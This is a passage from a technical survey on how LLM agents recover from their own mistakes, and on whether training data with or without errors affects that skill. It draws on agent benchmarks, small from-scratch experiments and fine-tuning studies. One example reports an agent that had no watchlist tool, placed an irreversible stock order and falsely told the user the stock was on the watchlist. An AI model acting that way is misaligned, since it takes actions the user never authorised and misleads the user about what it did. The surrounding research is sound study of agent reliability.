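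Duan and colleagues also examined 613 cases in which an agent repaired one error and later made another. Agents repaired 76.0 percent of the later errors when both were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and 47.5 percent when the types differed. They think agents may reuse the earlier correction, which is still in their history. That is plausible, but the higher rate could also arise because some types of error are easier to repair, and every same-type pair begins with an error the agent has already repaired. A fairer test would compare repair rates for first and second errors of the same type. There is no sign that an earlier repair helps with errors of a different type, since 47.5 percent is slightly below the overall repair rate.

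Agents succeeded no more often when they repaired only some of their errors than when they repaired none. Among 727 runs with errors, agents completed the task in 60.0 percent of runs where they repaired every error, 18.0 percent where they repaired some, and 20.6 percent where they repaired none. Agents probably repair more errors and succeed more often on easy tasks, so these figures do not establish how much the repairs contributed to success.

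### Restarting different agents from the same mistake

An agent that makes many trivial mistakes can have a high recovery rate without being good at recovery. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, get around this by giving every agent the same mistakes to repair. Ten open-weight models first attempted 487 tasks from τ²-bench, BFCL and AppWorld, a simulated collection of personal apps. A program flagged changes that departed from the reference solution, and after further checks Dokme and colleagues kept 129 mistakes. For each one they saved the history and the exact state of the environment just after the wrong action. Another agent can then load that saved state and continue the run as if the history were its own. (*CUA-Recovery*, another 2026 benchmark, also starts from agents' natural errors, in desktop software.)

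The agent gets one of four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the location of that action, or a plan for repairing it. Dokme and colleagues score correction separately from complete recovery. Correction means the mistake's effect is gone at the end of the run. Complete recovery also requires the agent to finish the original task and leave protected data intact. In tasks with a simulated user, the agent must also tell the user about the mistake, follow the company's rules and make no false claims.

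| | No help | Notice | Location | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol, correction | 21% | 21% | 27% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, complete recovery | 16% | 15% | 16% | 27% |
| All 12 models, correction | 2% | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| All 12 models, complete recovery | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, was the best of the 12, though it did not run on the AppWorld mistakes. Its rate of 16 percent without help is far below the rates that Duan and colleagues report for older models, and the choice of mistakes is an important reason. Every mistake in *SecondChance* changed something in the environment, which excludes calls that merely fail, like the wrong call in the Alice run. In a typical case, an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line and gets a message that the operation succeeded. Most of the benchmark's mistakes therefore give the agent no warning.

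Some mistakes cannot be fixed. In one run, the user asked the agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist tool at that point, so it placed an order for a share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The trading tool can cancel an order but cannot remove it from the record, so no action restores the original state. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 mistakes were impossible to fix, carried out a working fix for 57, and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. On the 37 fixable mistakes from τ²-bench and BFCL, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54 percent of recoveries with a plan, and an average of 32 percent across the other three conditions.

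In 30 BFCL runs traced state by state, nine mistakes were impossible to fix as soon as the agent made them, and 14 were still fixable at the end of the run. These counts measure, on real tasks, the recoverability that appears in DAgger's bound.

Task success was a poor measure of recovery. In AppWorld, 40 of 84 successful continuations left the original mistake in place, including some that left a duplicate payment. An agent could also correct a mistake and still fail the task. In τ²-bench, Llama-3.3-70B with a repair plan corrected 10 of 38 mistakes but completed no recoveries, because the users still did not get what they had asked for.

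How much an unrepaired mistake lowers the score depends on the benchmark. When the harness corrected 18 fixable BFCL mistakes before ten open-weight models took over, task success rose by 44.4 percentage points compared with no help. BFCL checks the application's data after every turn, so an uncorrected mistake usually fails the task, whereas AppWorld's tests evidently miss many of them.

### Noticing, diagnosing and repairing

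An agent recovers by noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause and repairing the effects. The *SecondChance* results suggest that noticing is not the only obstacle. Most models did no better when the harness identified the wrong action. They improved only when given a plan that explained what the action had changed and how to undo it. Repairing the error was also only part of recovering from it. Giving models the exact corrective calls raised correction by a further 14.4 points over the plan, but raised complete recovery by only 3.3 points, which could be due to chance.

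Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied agents that work through the command line, where silent mistakes are common. They annotated 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench by seven models released in 2025, each in three harnesses. An AI model drafted the annotations and people made the final decisions. Of the 610 successful runs, 71 percent contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. Keeping only successful runs would therefore leave many recoveries in the data, while deleting failed steps would alter most of those runs.

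In each of the 1,184 failed runs, the annotators looked for the decisive error, the one that determined the failure. In the median run it came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble at around step 16. One agent tried to change into a project's directory at step 2. The command failed silently, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong place before a version-control command at step 23 reported that the directory was not a repository.

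Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74 and 72 percent). Agents responded to at least one such sign in 92 percent of the successful runs, but in only 37 percent of the failed ones. Part of this gap comes from the way Zhao and colleagues measured it, which weakens the evidence that ignoring error messages causes failure. They counted only responses made before the run became unrecoverable. In failed runs, that was typically one step after the decisive error, so agents in successful runs had much longer to respond.

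In 24 percent of failed runs, the agent also noticed a problem but misdiagnosed it, then spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong thing. These misdirected repairs made up 39 percent of all steps taken after failure was settled. In another 15 percent of failed runs, the agent kept repeating an approach that did not work. A student might behave like this because it has learned mainly to continue its existing plan or because it knows no other approach, and the annotations don't show which.

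In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower skill, returning a computer to an earlier state. They stopped a successful run partway, had the same model make a deliberate wrong move, and let the agent carry on. The repair passed if the screen matched the earlier one and replaying the rest of the original actions still completed the task. The replay catches hidden damage, such as a changed settings file, that comparing screenshots would miss.

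The agents seldom restored the earlier state without being told to. EvoCUA-32B, an open model built for computer use, did so less than 1 percent of the time. An explicit instruction to restore that state, along with a picture of it, raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points across agents. Bang and colleagues conclude that the models have this ability but do not use it during ordinary work. The low rates without instructions probably understate how well agents handle mistakes, because an agent that finishes the task without returning to the earlier state still fails this test.

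In both this study and *SecondChance*, agents repaired more mistakes once they knew what the result should look like. Telling agents about a mistake made little difference in *SecondChance*, but an instruction that includes the target state is more like that study's repair plan than its notice. An agent working alone doesn't have this information, and recovery examples in training might teach it how to find it.

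### Whether reinforcement learning improves recovery

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning exposes the model to its own mistakes, but no demonstrator corrects them. If it teaches the model to recover, a loss of recovery skill caused by cleaned data might be temporary.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared Qwen3 models before and after multi-turn reinforcement learning. Their most direct test of recovery used 191 unfinished BFCL runs that contained a tool-call error, 100 from the original model and 91 from the trained one. Both models read the same histories and chose one next action for each. The trained model corrected the error in 41.4 percent of cases and the original model in 27.2 percent.

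Two further experiments suggest that this reflects recovery rather than better actions in general. One used FrozenLake, a puzzle in which the agent crosses a grid, and the other programming problems with feedback from tests. Zhu and colleagues gave both models the same situations and scored each model's actions.

| | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
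| Situations after an injected error where it acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Task success from those errors, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Task success from those errors, original model | 38.6% | 22.9% |

The trained model did clearly better than the original after an error, but no better, and perhaps slightly worse, in ordinary situations. In terms of the two-state model, training seems to have raised r without lowering ε. Such an agent needs enough turns to make its repairs. When allowed all ten turns on the programming problems, the 4-billion-parameter version solved 59.0 percent in at least one of eight attempts, against 48.3 percent for the original. With a quarter of the turns, it solved fewer than the original, 29.2 percent against 34.0 percent.

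By contrast, Li and Cai found that training Qwen3-8B with Reinforce++, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reduced its errors but hardly changed its recovery rates. Their method, which adds practice at resuming earlier runs from points where they ran into trouble, raised the step recovery rate by 2.49 percentage points over Reinforce++ and the complete recovery rate by 2.70.

The two results may be compatible. Li and Cai let each model make its own errors. If reinforcement learning mostly eliminates the easy ones, the remaining errors are harder, and recovery skill could have improved even though the recovery rate did not change. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models on shared histories, so their comparison is better evidence on recovery skill. However, it covers only the next action after a faulty tool call, which is a much smaller task than finding and undoing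 a silent mistake.

Neither study tests whether later training can restore a skill that cleaned data removed. Both start from the released Qwen3 models without first fine-tuning them on cleaned runs. To show restoration, researchers would have to measure error recovery before that fine-tuning, after it, and again after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning might not restore the skill, because it can only reward repairs the model makes, and a model that had lost the skill almost entirely would seldom make any.

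### The missing training histories

Bang and colleagues come closest to blaming the training data. Instructions to restore an earlier state helped general-purpose models much more than EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which have both had extensive further training for computer use. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move toward completing the task may have weakened these two models' existing ability to go back.

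Some of the study's other figures fit this idea. EvoCUA-32B completed 54.9 percent of OSWorld tasks without any recovery prompting, against 38.8 percent for the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B, yet it was worse at restoring an earlier state. But the two models also differ in size and in much else about their training. The study does not compare either specialist with the model it was built from, or establish how many mistakes the specialists' training runs contained.

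The same information is missing for nearly every model in these studies. Agents often need to recover from mistakes and often fail to, but their recovery rates don't show whether mistakes had been removed from their training data. Size alone does not explain the differences in these rates. With a repair plan, Gemma-4-31B completed 12 percent of recoveries in *SecondChance*, while the far larger Qwen3-235B completed 2 percent. Training data is one of several other possible causes. Testing its effect would require training two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with the mistakes and one without, and then restarting both from the same errors.

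## Small models trained from scratch with and without mistakes

In work from 2024 and 2025, researchers trained small models on number games, puzzles and school-style arithmetic, giving one model solutions that included mistakes and their corrections, and another clean solutions. Each model started from random weights. A released model such as Qwen3 was pretrained on ordinary text and code containing many corrections, so when it recovers from an error, nobody can tell how much its fine-tuning contributed. When a model is trained from scratch on computer-generated problems, its training data contains only the mistakes the experimenter put there.

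The drawback of this control is that the models are tiny by current standards, with 17 million parameters in one case and 250 million in another, and each can do only one task.

### A number game with dead ends

In Countdown, the player combines a few numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used games with four starting numbers. Each operation replaces two numbers with their result, so a game takes three operations. There are 1,152 possible paths, most of them wrong.

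A search program can write down everything it tries as text. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, who later used the same game, give an example with the target 16:

| Numbers left | Operation tried | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 96, 11, 78, 22 | 96 − 78 = 18 | Go on with 11, 22, 18 |
| 11, 22, 18 | 22 − 11 = 11 | Go on with 18, 11 |
| 18, 11 | 18 − 11 = 7 | Not 16 |
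| 18, 11 | 18 + 11 = 29 | Not 16; return to 11, 22, 18 |
| 11, 22, 18 | 18 − 11 = 7 | Go on with 22, 7 |
| 22, 7 | 22 − 7 = 15 | Not 16 |
| 22, 7 | 22 + 7 = 29 | Not 16; return to 11, 22, 18 |
| 11, 22, 18 | 22 ÷ 11 = 2 | Go on with 18, 2 |
| 18, 2 | 18 − 2 = 16 | Target reached |

The search returns to 11, 22 and 18 twice, so it keeps its first subtraction, which was right. The clean solution consists of the first row and the last two rows.

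Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 such searches with 12 strategies. Only about 57 percent reached the target, and the failed searches stayed in the data. The researchers trained one model with 250 million parameters on these searches and an identical model on a correct solution to each of the 500,000 problems. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.27 percent and the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.73 percent, although the search data contained only 285,000 correct answers.

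The searching model could make more attempts at each problem and learned from more text, so this result does not prove that clean data halves performance. It could write up to 4,096 tokens and passed if a correct path appeared anywhere in them, while the other model had learned to write one solution and stop. A search is also many times longer than a solution, so the searching model saw much more text over the same number of training steps.

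### Retracted steps in arithmetic problems

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran a stricter comparison. A program generates word problems about quantities that depend on one another. In one problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. The sum is 30, but the answer is 7 because the arithmetic wraps around at 23 to keep the numbers small. Each sentence of a solution works out one quantity. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

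The researchers put this same mistake into the training data. Before each sentence of a solution, the program inserts, with a fixed probability, the start of a wrong sentence that names a quantity the model cannot compute yet. A special marker meaning "go back" follows, and then the correct sentence. The program may insert several false starts in a row, so a probability of 0.5 gives an average of one false start per correct sentence.

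Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so a model whose data contained more false starts saw fewer problems. In the easier collection, training problems needed at most 15 operations and the hardest test problems needed 23. In the harder collection, the corresponding numbers were 21 and 32. The table gives accuracy on one set of 23-operation problems and the average over all 30 test sets. "Masked" means Ye and colleagues applied loss masking to the false starts.

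| Rate of false starts | 23 operations | 23 operations, masked | All tests | All tests, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 78.3% | – | 91.8% | – |
| 0.05 | 78.8% | 82.3% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 0.1 | 81.7% | 84.0% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 90.9% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 93.2% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Results improved as the rate of mistakes in the training data rose, up to 0.5. Almost all of the improvement came on problems longer than those in training. On problems of familiar length, the model trained on clean data already scored above 99 percent, which fits the theory of Foster, Block and Misra that clean demonstrations are enough for a learner that can match its demonstrator. Retractions became valuable when problems went beyond what the model had practiced, as they often do for agents.

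The models made far fewer false starts than their training data contained. At a false-start rate of 0.2, a 12-sentence solution in the training data contains three false starts on average, but the trained model made fewer than 0.3 per problem, even on long problems and without masking. At a rate of 0.5, the model made between two and four per problem, and masking reduced that number. The models still found the shortest solutions.

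Ye and colleagues attribute this to how a model selects words. At a rate of 0.2, a correct sentence follows 80 percent of the time, so a model that favors likely continuations will nearly always write a correct one. Even at 0.5, the false starts are spread over many quantities, so any one false start can be less likely than a correct step.

For this reason, masking made little difference to accuracy here, and Ye and colleagues call it unnecessary. I don't expect that to hold for every agent recording, because a teacher's mistakes are not random.

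If the teacher in the Alice run usually tries the name before the number, the wrong call is the most likely one in the data, and a student trained without masking will learn to make it first.

Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler way to generate mistakes. They inserted the name of a quantity from later in the solution and then retracted it, without checking whether the model could already have computed it. At a rate of 0.1, this raised the average to 95.5 percent, slightly above the result for real mistakes at that rate. At 0.5, the average fell to 74.6 percent, far below the clean model, probably because some of the inserted steps were valid and the model was learning to retract them.

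### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

The internal state of the model trained only on clean solutions carried some information about its mistakes. Ye and colleagues trained a small classifier on that state to predict whether a given quantity was ready to compute, and it was 99 percent accurate. When the model began a wrong sentence, the classifier detected the problem about 60 percent of the time. The model continued the solution anyway, because its training data had no examples of correcting a mistake.

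Using the classifier to flag mistakes helped only a little. Each time it flagged a sentence, the software deleted the sentence and had the model write another, up to ten times per problem. On one set of 23-operation problems, this raised accuracy from 78 to 80 percent, while training on retractions raised it to about 95 percent. A perfect classifier would have helped much more, so part of the problem was that the classifier missed some mistakes.

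Ye and colleagues then tested whether later training could supply the missing skill. They fine-tuned the clean-data model on solutions with false starts at a rate of 0.2. Most of these runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

| Training | Average over all tests |
|---|---|
| Clean data only | 91.8% |
| Clean data, then LoRA on false starts | 85.2% to 92.9% |
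| Clean data, then full fine-tuning on false starts | 96.9% |
| False starts from the beginning | 96.2% |

LoRA barely helped at best, and the smallest LoRA models did worse than the clean model. Masking raised the worst LoRA result from 85.2 to 90.5 percent. Ye and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake requires the model to redo its internal planning, which a small adjustment to the weights cannot teach.

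The paper concludes that corrections belong in pretraining and strongly discourages teaching them by fine-tuning. Its results don't support a rule that broad, since full fine-tuning worked. Fine-tuning needed as much data as the original training, which is a serious drawback, but the model was also an extreme starting point because it had never seen a correction.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that released models whose later training contained few corrections seldom corrected errors in their own output, although they did respond to errors that came from outside. Adding the word "Wait" after the error often prompted a correction. These models seem to have the skill already but not use it, and bringing it out may take much less training than Ye and colleagues needed for small models trained from scratch.

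Other attempts to teach error recovery by fine-tuning have gone badly. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) trained released models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and Sudoku problems with injected, masked errors. On Sudoku, one model recognized 94 percent of injected errors, but only 8 percent of the errors that a copy trained on clean solutions made on its own. In a pilot experiment, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found that training on verified corrections made a model better at predicting corrections it had not seen, but not reliably better at recovering from an error.

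It is unclear why the same idea worked so well for Ye and colleagues. On multiplication, Wu and colleagues' injector could reproduce at least 95 percent of the models' actual errors, so gaps in the injected errors do not explain the difference. The false starts in the word problems may be easier to handle because the model retracts them before calculating anything.

### When starting over beats going back

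Qin and colleagues returned to Countdown to remove the unequal chances in the earlier comparison. They trained one model with 17 million parameters on full searches and another on only the successful searches, with the dead ends deleted. Of the experiments here, this is the closest to what agent developers do when they clean recorded runs.

At test time, both models got the same amount of computation. The model trained on searches used it for one long attempt, while the model trained on clean solutions made many short, independent attempts and passed if any of them was correct. On Countdown, the model trained on clean solutions won at every compute budget. On hard 9-by-9 Sudoku puzzles, with models of 38 million parameters, the model trained on searches won.

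The backtracking model did worse than the clean model on Countdown partly because it copied the search program's way of searching, including its inefficiencies. It tended to make many mistakes on the problems where the search program had made many. The clean model had no search to copy, and solved most of the problems it could solve within ten attempts. The search program had solved only 57 percent of the training problems, and the backtracking model was already near that level. Larger backtracking models, up to 144 million parameters, did no better, while larger clean models kept improving. On Sudoku, the search program solved about 97 percent of puzzles, so the backtracking model could still learn a lot from it.

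The other reason was that full searches spell out steps that a model could work out silently, and long outputs take disproportionately more compute to generate. When Qin and colleagues left the last step of each line of search out of the training data, the model solved 124 of 200 test problems instead of 102, about as many as the clean model. In effect, they had removed the mistakes that the model could foresee and kept the rest. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies also helped, but not enough to beat the clean model.

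The two games differ most in depth. A Countdown solution has three steps, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. In a made-up example where a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, a three-step attempt succeeds 73 percent of the time, and two attempts give a 93 percent chance of at least one success. Over 50 steps, an attempt succeeds 0.5 percent of the time, and even 64 attempts give only a 28 percent chance. Starting over discards the correct steps along with the wrong one, and longer tasks have more correct steps to discard.

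Qin and colleagues checked this by changing the depth of each game. They joined two Countdown games end to end, so the player had to reach an intermediate target first. The clean model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the backtracking model overtook it. They also filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, which reduced the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters. Results for a smaller Sudoku model were inconclusive.

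The 51 to 26 percent result from *Stream of Search* therefore holds for a single attempt by each model, and does not establish that clean data make a worse model overall. On a short task, a model that cannot recover from a mistake can start over. This works only if attempts use few resources and have no lasting effects, and if there is a way to identify the correct answer. Agents often meet none of these conditions, and long runs like those Zou and colleagues collected are closer in depth to a Sudoku than to Countdown.

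After reinforcement learning, the backtracking model solved nearly 70 percent of Countdown problems at the largest budget, compared with 57 percent for the program it had learned from. The clean model solved about 42 percent on its first attempt, much more than before, but its attempts became so similar that further ones added little. The problems it now solved on the first attempt were ones it could already solve within 64 tries before this training. Reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more reliable, which is some evidence, from a single game, that it does not readily supply a skill missing from the earlier data.

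### Hidden dead ends and distracting histories

*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned released Qwen3 models rather than training from scratch, but one of its tasks resembles an agent's work more than Countdown does. The model has to find its way through a network while seeing only the moves available from its current position. A move that looks fine may lead to a dead end several moves later, so even a perfect player would sometimes have to backtrack.

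The model solved 3.8 percent of these networks when fine-tuned only on correct routes, and 76.5 percent when its training also included failed routes and the right point to return to. Some of this gain comes from the method, which alternates rounds of training and exploration. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, the full method reached 82 percent, compared with 65 percent for training on correct solutions. A fresh model fine-tuned once on the finished data reached 69 to 74 percent.

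A third task, rearranging stacks of blocks, gives a rare glimpse of what clean fine-tuning does to existing behavior:

| Model | Problems solved | Returns to an earlier step, per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0% | 114 |
| Fine-tuned on correct solutions | 29% | 0.03 |
| Trained with failed branches | 50% | 4.5 |

After fine-tuning on correct solutions, the model almost never went back. This is not a loss of recovery skill, because the original model's returns never led to a solution. But it shows that clean data can suppress a behavior almost completely, and such data would presumably suppress useful returns too.

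When a model in this study backtracked, the software deleted the failed branch from its context, so the model could repeat the mistake it had just abandoned. On Sudoku, models did notably better when the software left a short note about what had failed.

Keeping the whole history can also hurt performance. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 6 million parameters from scratch on searches for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false. At each step the input restates the current position, including the options already tried, so the earlier steps add nothing useful. The models still used those steps, and when given the same position with two different histories, they chose the same action only 71 percent of the time. An ordinary model with its full history solved 16.5 percent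 of the puzzles. A version that could not look back at earlier decisions solved 93 percent when the researchers also removed those decisions from its input.

An agent rarely gets such a complete summary of its position. The error message in its history may be the only record of why a command failed, so deleting it could do more harm than the distraction of keeping it. But long stretches of failed work in a training example still have a downside, and a short account of what went wrong may be more useful than the full record.

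### Mistakes in text and mistakes in files

The finding most likely to carry over to agents is that models seldom learn to backtrack from examples that contain no backtracking. The experiments also suggest that training on data with mistakes need not make a model error-prone, as long as the correct step remains the most likely one. They are mostly evidence that clean data fail to teach recovery. They cannot show whether training on clean data destroys an existing recovery skill, because a model trained from scratch has none to lose.

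The mistakes in these tasks are also unusually easy to notice. A Countdown search compares each final number with the target, and in the word problems the retraction marker comes immediately after the wrong name. In the failed command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, signs of trouble typically appeared long after the mistake. A student model that has practiced only immediate retractions has not learned to trace a late sign of trouble back to the mistake that caused it.

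Most importantly, the mistakes exist only in the model's own text. To leave a dead end in Countdown, the model writes down 11, 22 and 18 again and continues from there. The abandoned subtraction takes up some space but has no other effect. In DAgger's terms, u is a few lines of text. An agent that has overwritten a file or sent a payment cannot undo it by restating its earlier state, and learning a marker that means "go back" does not teach it the further actions a repair would take.

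## Agent fine-tuning with the mistakes removed or kept

A few teams have made similar comparisons with agents that use real tools, fine-tuning released models on runs with and without mistakes. *RS-Claw-Evolution*, a project that trains small models to analyze satellite data, comes closest to testing whether removing mistakes weakens error recovery.

### Three training sets for the same agent

The agent answers multiple-choice questions from the Earth-Bench benchmark. For one question, it must find on how many days in July 2023 more than 30 percent of a region on the southern edge of the Sahara was hotter than 315 kelvins. The agent writes a short Python program that can call any of 104 tools, reads the output, and writes the next program. It has at most 25 turns and must read a tool's documentation before calling it.

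Earth-Bench has 248 tasks. The researchers set aside 60 that mostly fetch stored results, trained on 12 of the rest, and tested on the remaining 176. The reference solutions to the training tasks use only 28 of the 104 tools, so the test often goes beyond what a student has practiced.

The researchers built three training sets from the same 12 tasks, each with 100 runs per task, or 1,200 in all:

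- The error-free set contains correct programs that people checked by hand. Qwen3-32B, the teacher model, wrote the reasoning that goes with them.
- The full set contains successful runs by Qwen3-32B itself, including its failed steps and repairs. The student learns to produce every action.
- The masked set contains the same runs as the full set, but loss masking keeps the student from learning to produce the failed steps.

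A step counts as failed if the program crashes, a tool returns an error, or the agent breaks a rule of the harness, for example by submitting the same code twice. In the teacher's runs, 2,887 of 17,816 steps failed, about 2.4 per run.

Without hints, the teacher solved the training tasks in 23.5 percent of attempts and failed all 100 attempts at each of two tasks. The researchers therefore had Qwen3-32B write a hint for each task based on its own failures and the reference solution. With the hints, its success rate rose to 69.3 percent. The researchers removed the hints from the runs before training the students.

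### More right answers and more failed steps

The researchers trained two student models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They calculated the share of the agent's steps that failed in each test task, then averaged it over tasks. They call this average the error interaction rate.

| Training | 4B, correct answers | 4B, failed steps | 8B, correct answers | 8B, failed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
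| None | 31.8% | 45.8% | 19.3% | 53.1% |
| Error-free set | 33.5% | 57.4% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| Full set | 37.5% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 23.7% |
| Masked set | 41.5% | 31.6% | 46.6% | 18.0% |

After training on error-free runs, both models answered more questions correctly, yet a larger share of their steps failed. Better tool choice probably explains part of the improvement. The 4B model used 47.6 percent of the tools in the reference solutions before training and 54.2 percent afterwards, and the 8B model improved by a similar amount. The models seem to have learned which tools a task needs, but not how to call them reliably. An agent with 25 turns can fail on more than half of them and still have about ten left for useful work.

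The combined finding is weaker than it appears in the table, because the evidence for its two parts comes from different models. The 4B model answered only three more of the 176 questions correctly, which could easily be luck. The 8B model answered 28 more correctly, but its share of failed steps rose by only 4.7 percentage points. Because a share must lie between 0 and 100 percent, the standard error is at most 3.8 points for an average over 176 tasks and at most 5.3 points for the difference between two independent averages. Judged by these upper bounds, the 4B model's 11.6-point rise in failed steps is probably real, while the 8B model's rise may be noise.

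The difference between the error-free and full sets is much clearer. The share of failed steps was 20.5 points lower at 4B and 34.1 points lower at 8B for students trained on the full set than for those trained on the error-free set. If students simply copied their training data, those trained on the full set would fail more often, because about 16 percent of its steps failed and the error-free set had no failed steps. The result instead matches what the theory of covariate shift predicts for a student that reaches situations missing from its training data.

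Differences in accuracy are less certain. Training on the full set produced 7 more correct answers than training on the error-free set at 4B and 17 more at 8B. If the scores came from independent samples of questions, the standard error of each difference would be about 5 points, so the 4-point gap at 4B could easily be due to chance and the 9.7-point gap at 8B would be borderline. Because the students answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would probably be more precise.

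The full and masked sets differ only in the loss, so this is the cleanest comparison of the three. Masking added 7 correct answers at 4B and 3 at 8B, and lowered the share of failed steps by 5.3 and 5.7 percentage points, respectively. Masking seems to help, but much less than including the mistakes does.

### What a failed step measures

*RS-Claw-Evolution* presents the higher error rate after error-free training as a failure to learn recovery, but its appendix says the same rate measures error avoidance. The rate depends on both skills. An agent that makes one mistake and repeats it five times has as many failed steps as an agent that makes six separate mistakes and fixes each immediately.

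The two-state model shows why these explanations are hard to separate. If an agent is off track whenever its latest step has failed, the share of failed steps over a long run is ε/(ε + r), where ε is the chance of a new error and r is the chance of recovering from one. With ε = 0.27 and r = 0.32, the share is 45.8 percent, which matches the 4B model before training. The share rises to about 57.4 percent if the model gets worse at recovery (r falls to 0.20) or if it makes more errors (ε rises to 0.43), with the other parameter unchanged.

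The share of failures also depends on the number of successful steps. Four failures are 40 percent of ten steps but 57 percent of seven. If the error-free programs taught students to do more work in each step, the share of failures could rise even if they failed no more often. The average number of steps for each student would help settle this, but the paper gives it only for models trained on the masked set.

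The measure also misses mistakes that produce no error message. If the agent passes the wrong file to a tool and the tool returns a plausible temperature, the step counts as a success. Many of the errors that agents rarely repair are of this kind, so the results mostly concern errors that do produce a message.

Accuracy is an imperfect check, since an agent can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. One task was to find the average surface temperature of part of the Taklamakan Desert. Before training, the 4B model called a tool that does not exist, then a tool meant for another purpose, then a third with the wrong kind of input. It gave up and guessed 294.65 kelvins because deserts are usually about that warm. The guess was wrong, but similar ones must sometimes be right.

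After training on the masked set, the same model ran into a different problem. Its search missed some of the four input files because two had dates written with hyphens and the other two had underscores. It looked at the file names again, found the missing files, and reached the correct answer of 301.22 kelvins in 11 turns. The model did recover from its mistake, but the researchers chose the example, and they show no run of the student trained on error-free trajectories on the same task.

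A direct test of recovery would start all the trained student models from the same saved state just after an error, as Zhu and colleagues did with models before and after reinforcement learning. It would show which students can recover, regardless of how often they make errors themselves.

### What else differed between the training sets

The error-free set differs from the full set in more than its lack of mistakes. In the full set, Qwen3-32B chose each action after reasoning about what it had seen. In the error-free set, it wrote reasoning for code that people had already checked. Such reasoning can sound sensible but leave out whatever led to the code. The students also belong to the same model family as the teacher, so they may learn more easily from programs it wrote.

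The two datasets probably also differ in variety. The teacher sampled its runs, so 100 successful runs of a task can reach the answer in many different ways. The error-free set may well repeat a few programs with new reasoning, since checking 1,200 different programs by hand would take a lot of work. If so, a student trained for two passes over the data would see nearly the same solution 200 times, which could make it brittle whether or not mistakes are useful.

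Equal numbers of runs also need not mean equal amounts of training. Runs without failed attempts are probably shorter and so contain fewer actions to learn from. (*CUA-Recovery* handles this problem with a control that matches the number of training tokens.)

The hints, however, may have put the full and masked sets at a disadvantage. The teacher could use a hint to choose an action, but the student had to learn that action without seeing the hint. Deleting an error message creates the same missing-information problem. If the missing hints hurt training, the benefit of keeping mistakes was larger than the results suggest.

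The demonstrations in the error-free set were written without errors from the start, rather than made by deleting mistakes from recorded runs. Deleting the 2,887 failed steps from the teacher's 1,200 runs would give a natural fourth training set. It would have the same tasks, author and hints as the full set, so any difference in the students' results would come from the deletion. Without it, the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that students did better with a model's own successful runs, mistakes included, than with hand-checked solutions.

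Having only 12 training tasks limits how far even this conclusion extends. They cover six areas of remote sensing, but a student tested on 176 other tasks will keep encountering unfamiliar tools and file names. Ye and colleagues found that retractions helped small models mainly on problems longer than those in training. Recovery examples may likewise matter most when the training tasks cover little of what the student is tested on, so a student trained on thousands of tasks might lose less from error-free data.

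### Whether reinforcement learning closes the gap

Reinforcement learning reduced the remaining errors in *RS-Claw-Evolution*. A standard algorithm that rewarded only correct answers, applied to the 4B model trained on the masked set, lowered the share of failed steps from 31.6 to 10.3 percent and raised accuracy from 41.5 to 58.5 percent. The paper's own version of the algorithm reached 6.1 percent failed steps and 65.9 percent accuracy. Every reported reinforcement learning run started from a model whose training data had visible mistakes, so it is unknown whether the students trained on error-free data would have caught up.

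Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial answer in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*. Their agents learn to try out unfamiliar tools before starting the task. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.1, first calls tools with sample inputs to see how they behave, then solves the task and corrects itself when something goes wrong. A filter keeps only successful runs that include a plan, a deliberate trial and a self-correction.

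The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on StableToolBench, a collection of questions that the agent answers by calling online services. GPT-4o judged whether each answer solved the problem.

| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| Direct solutions only | 53.8% | 61.5% |
| Trials and self-correction | 59.7% | 66.4% |
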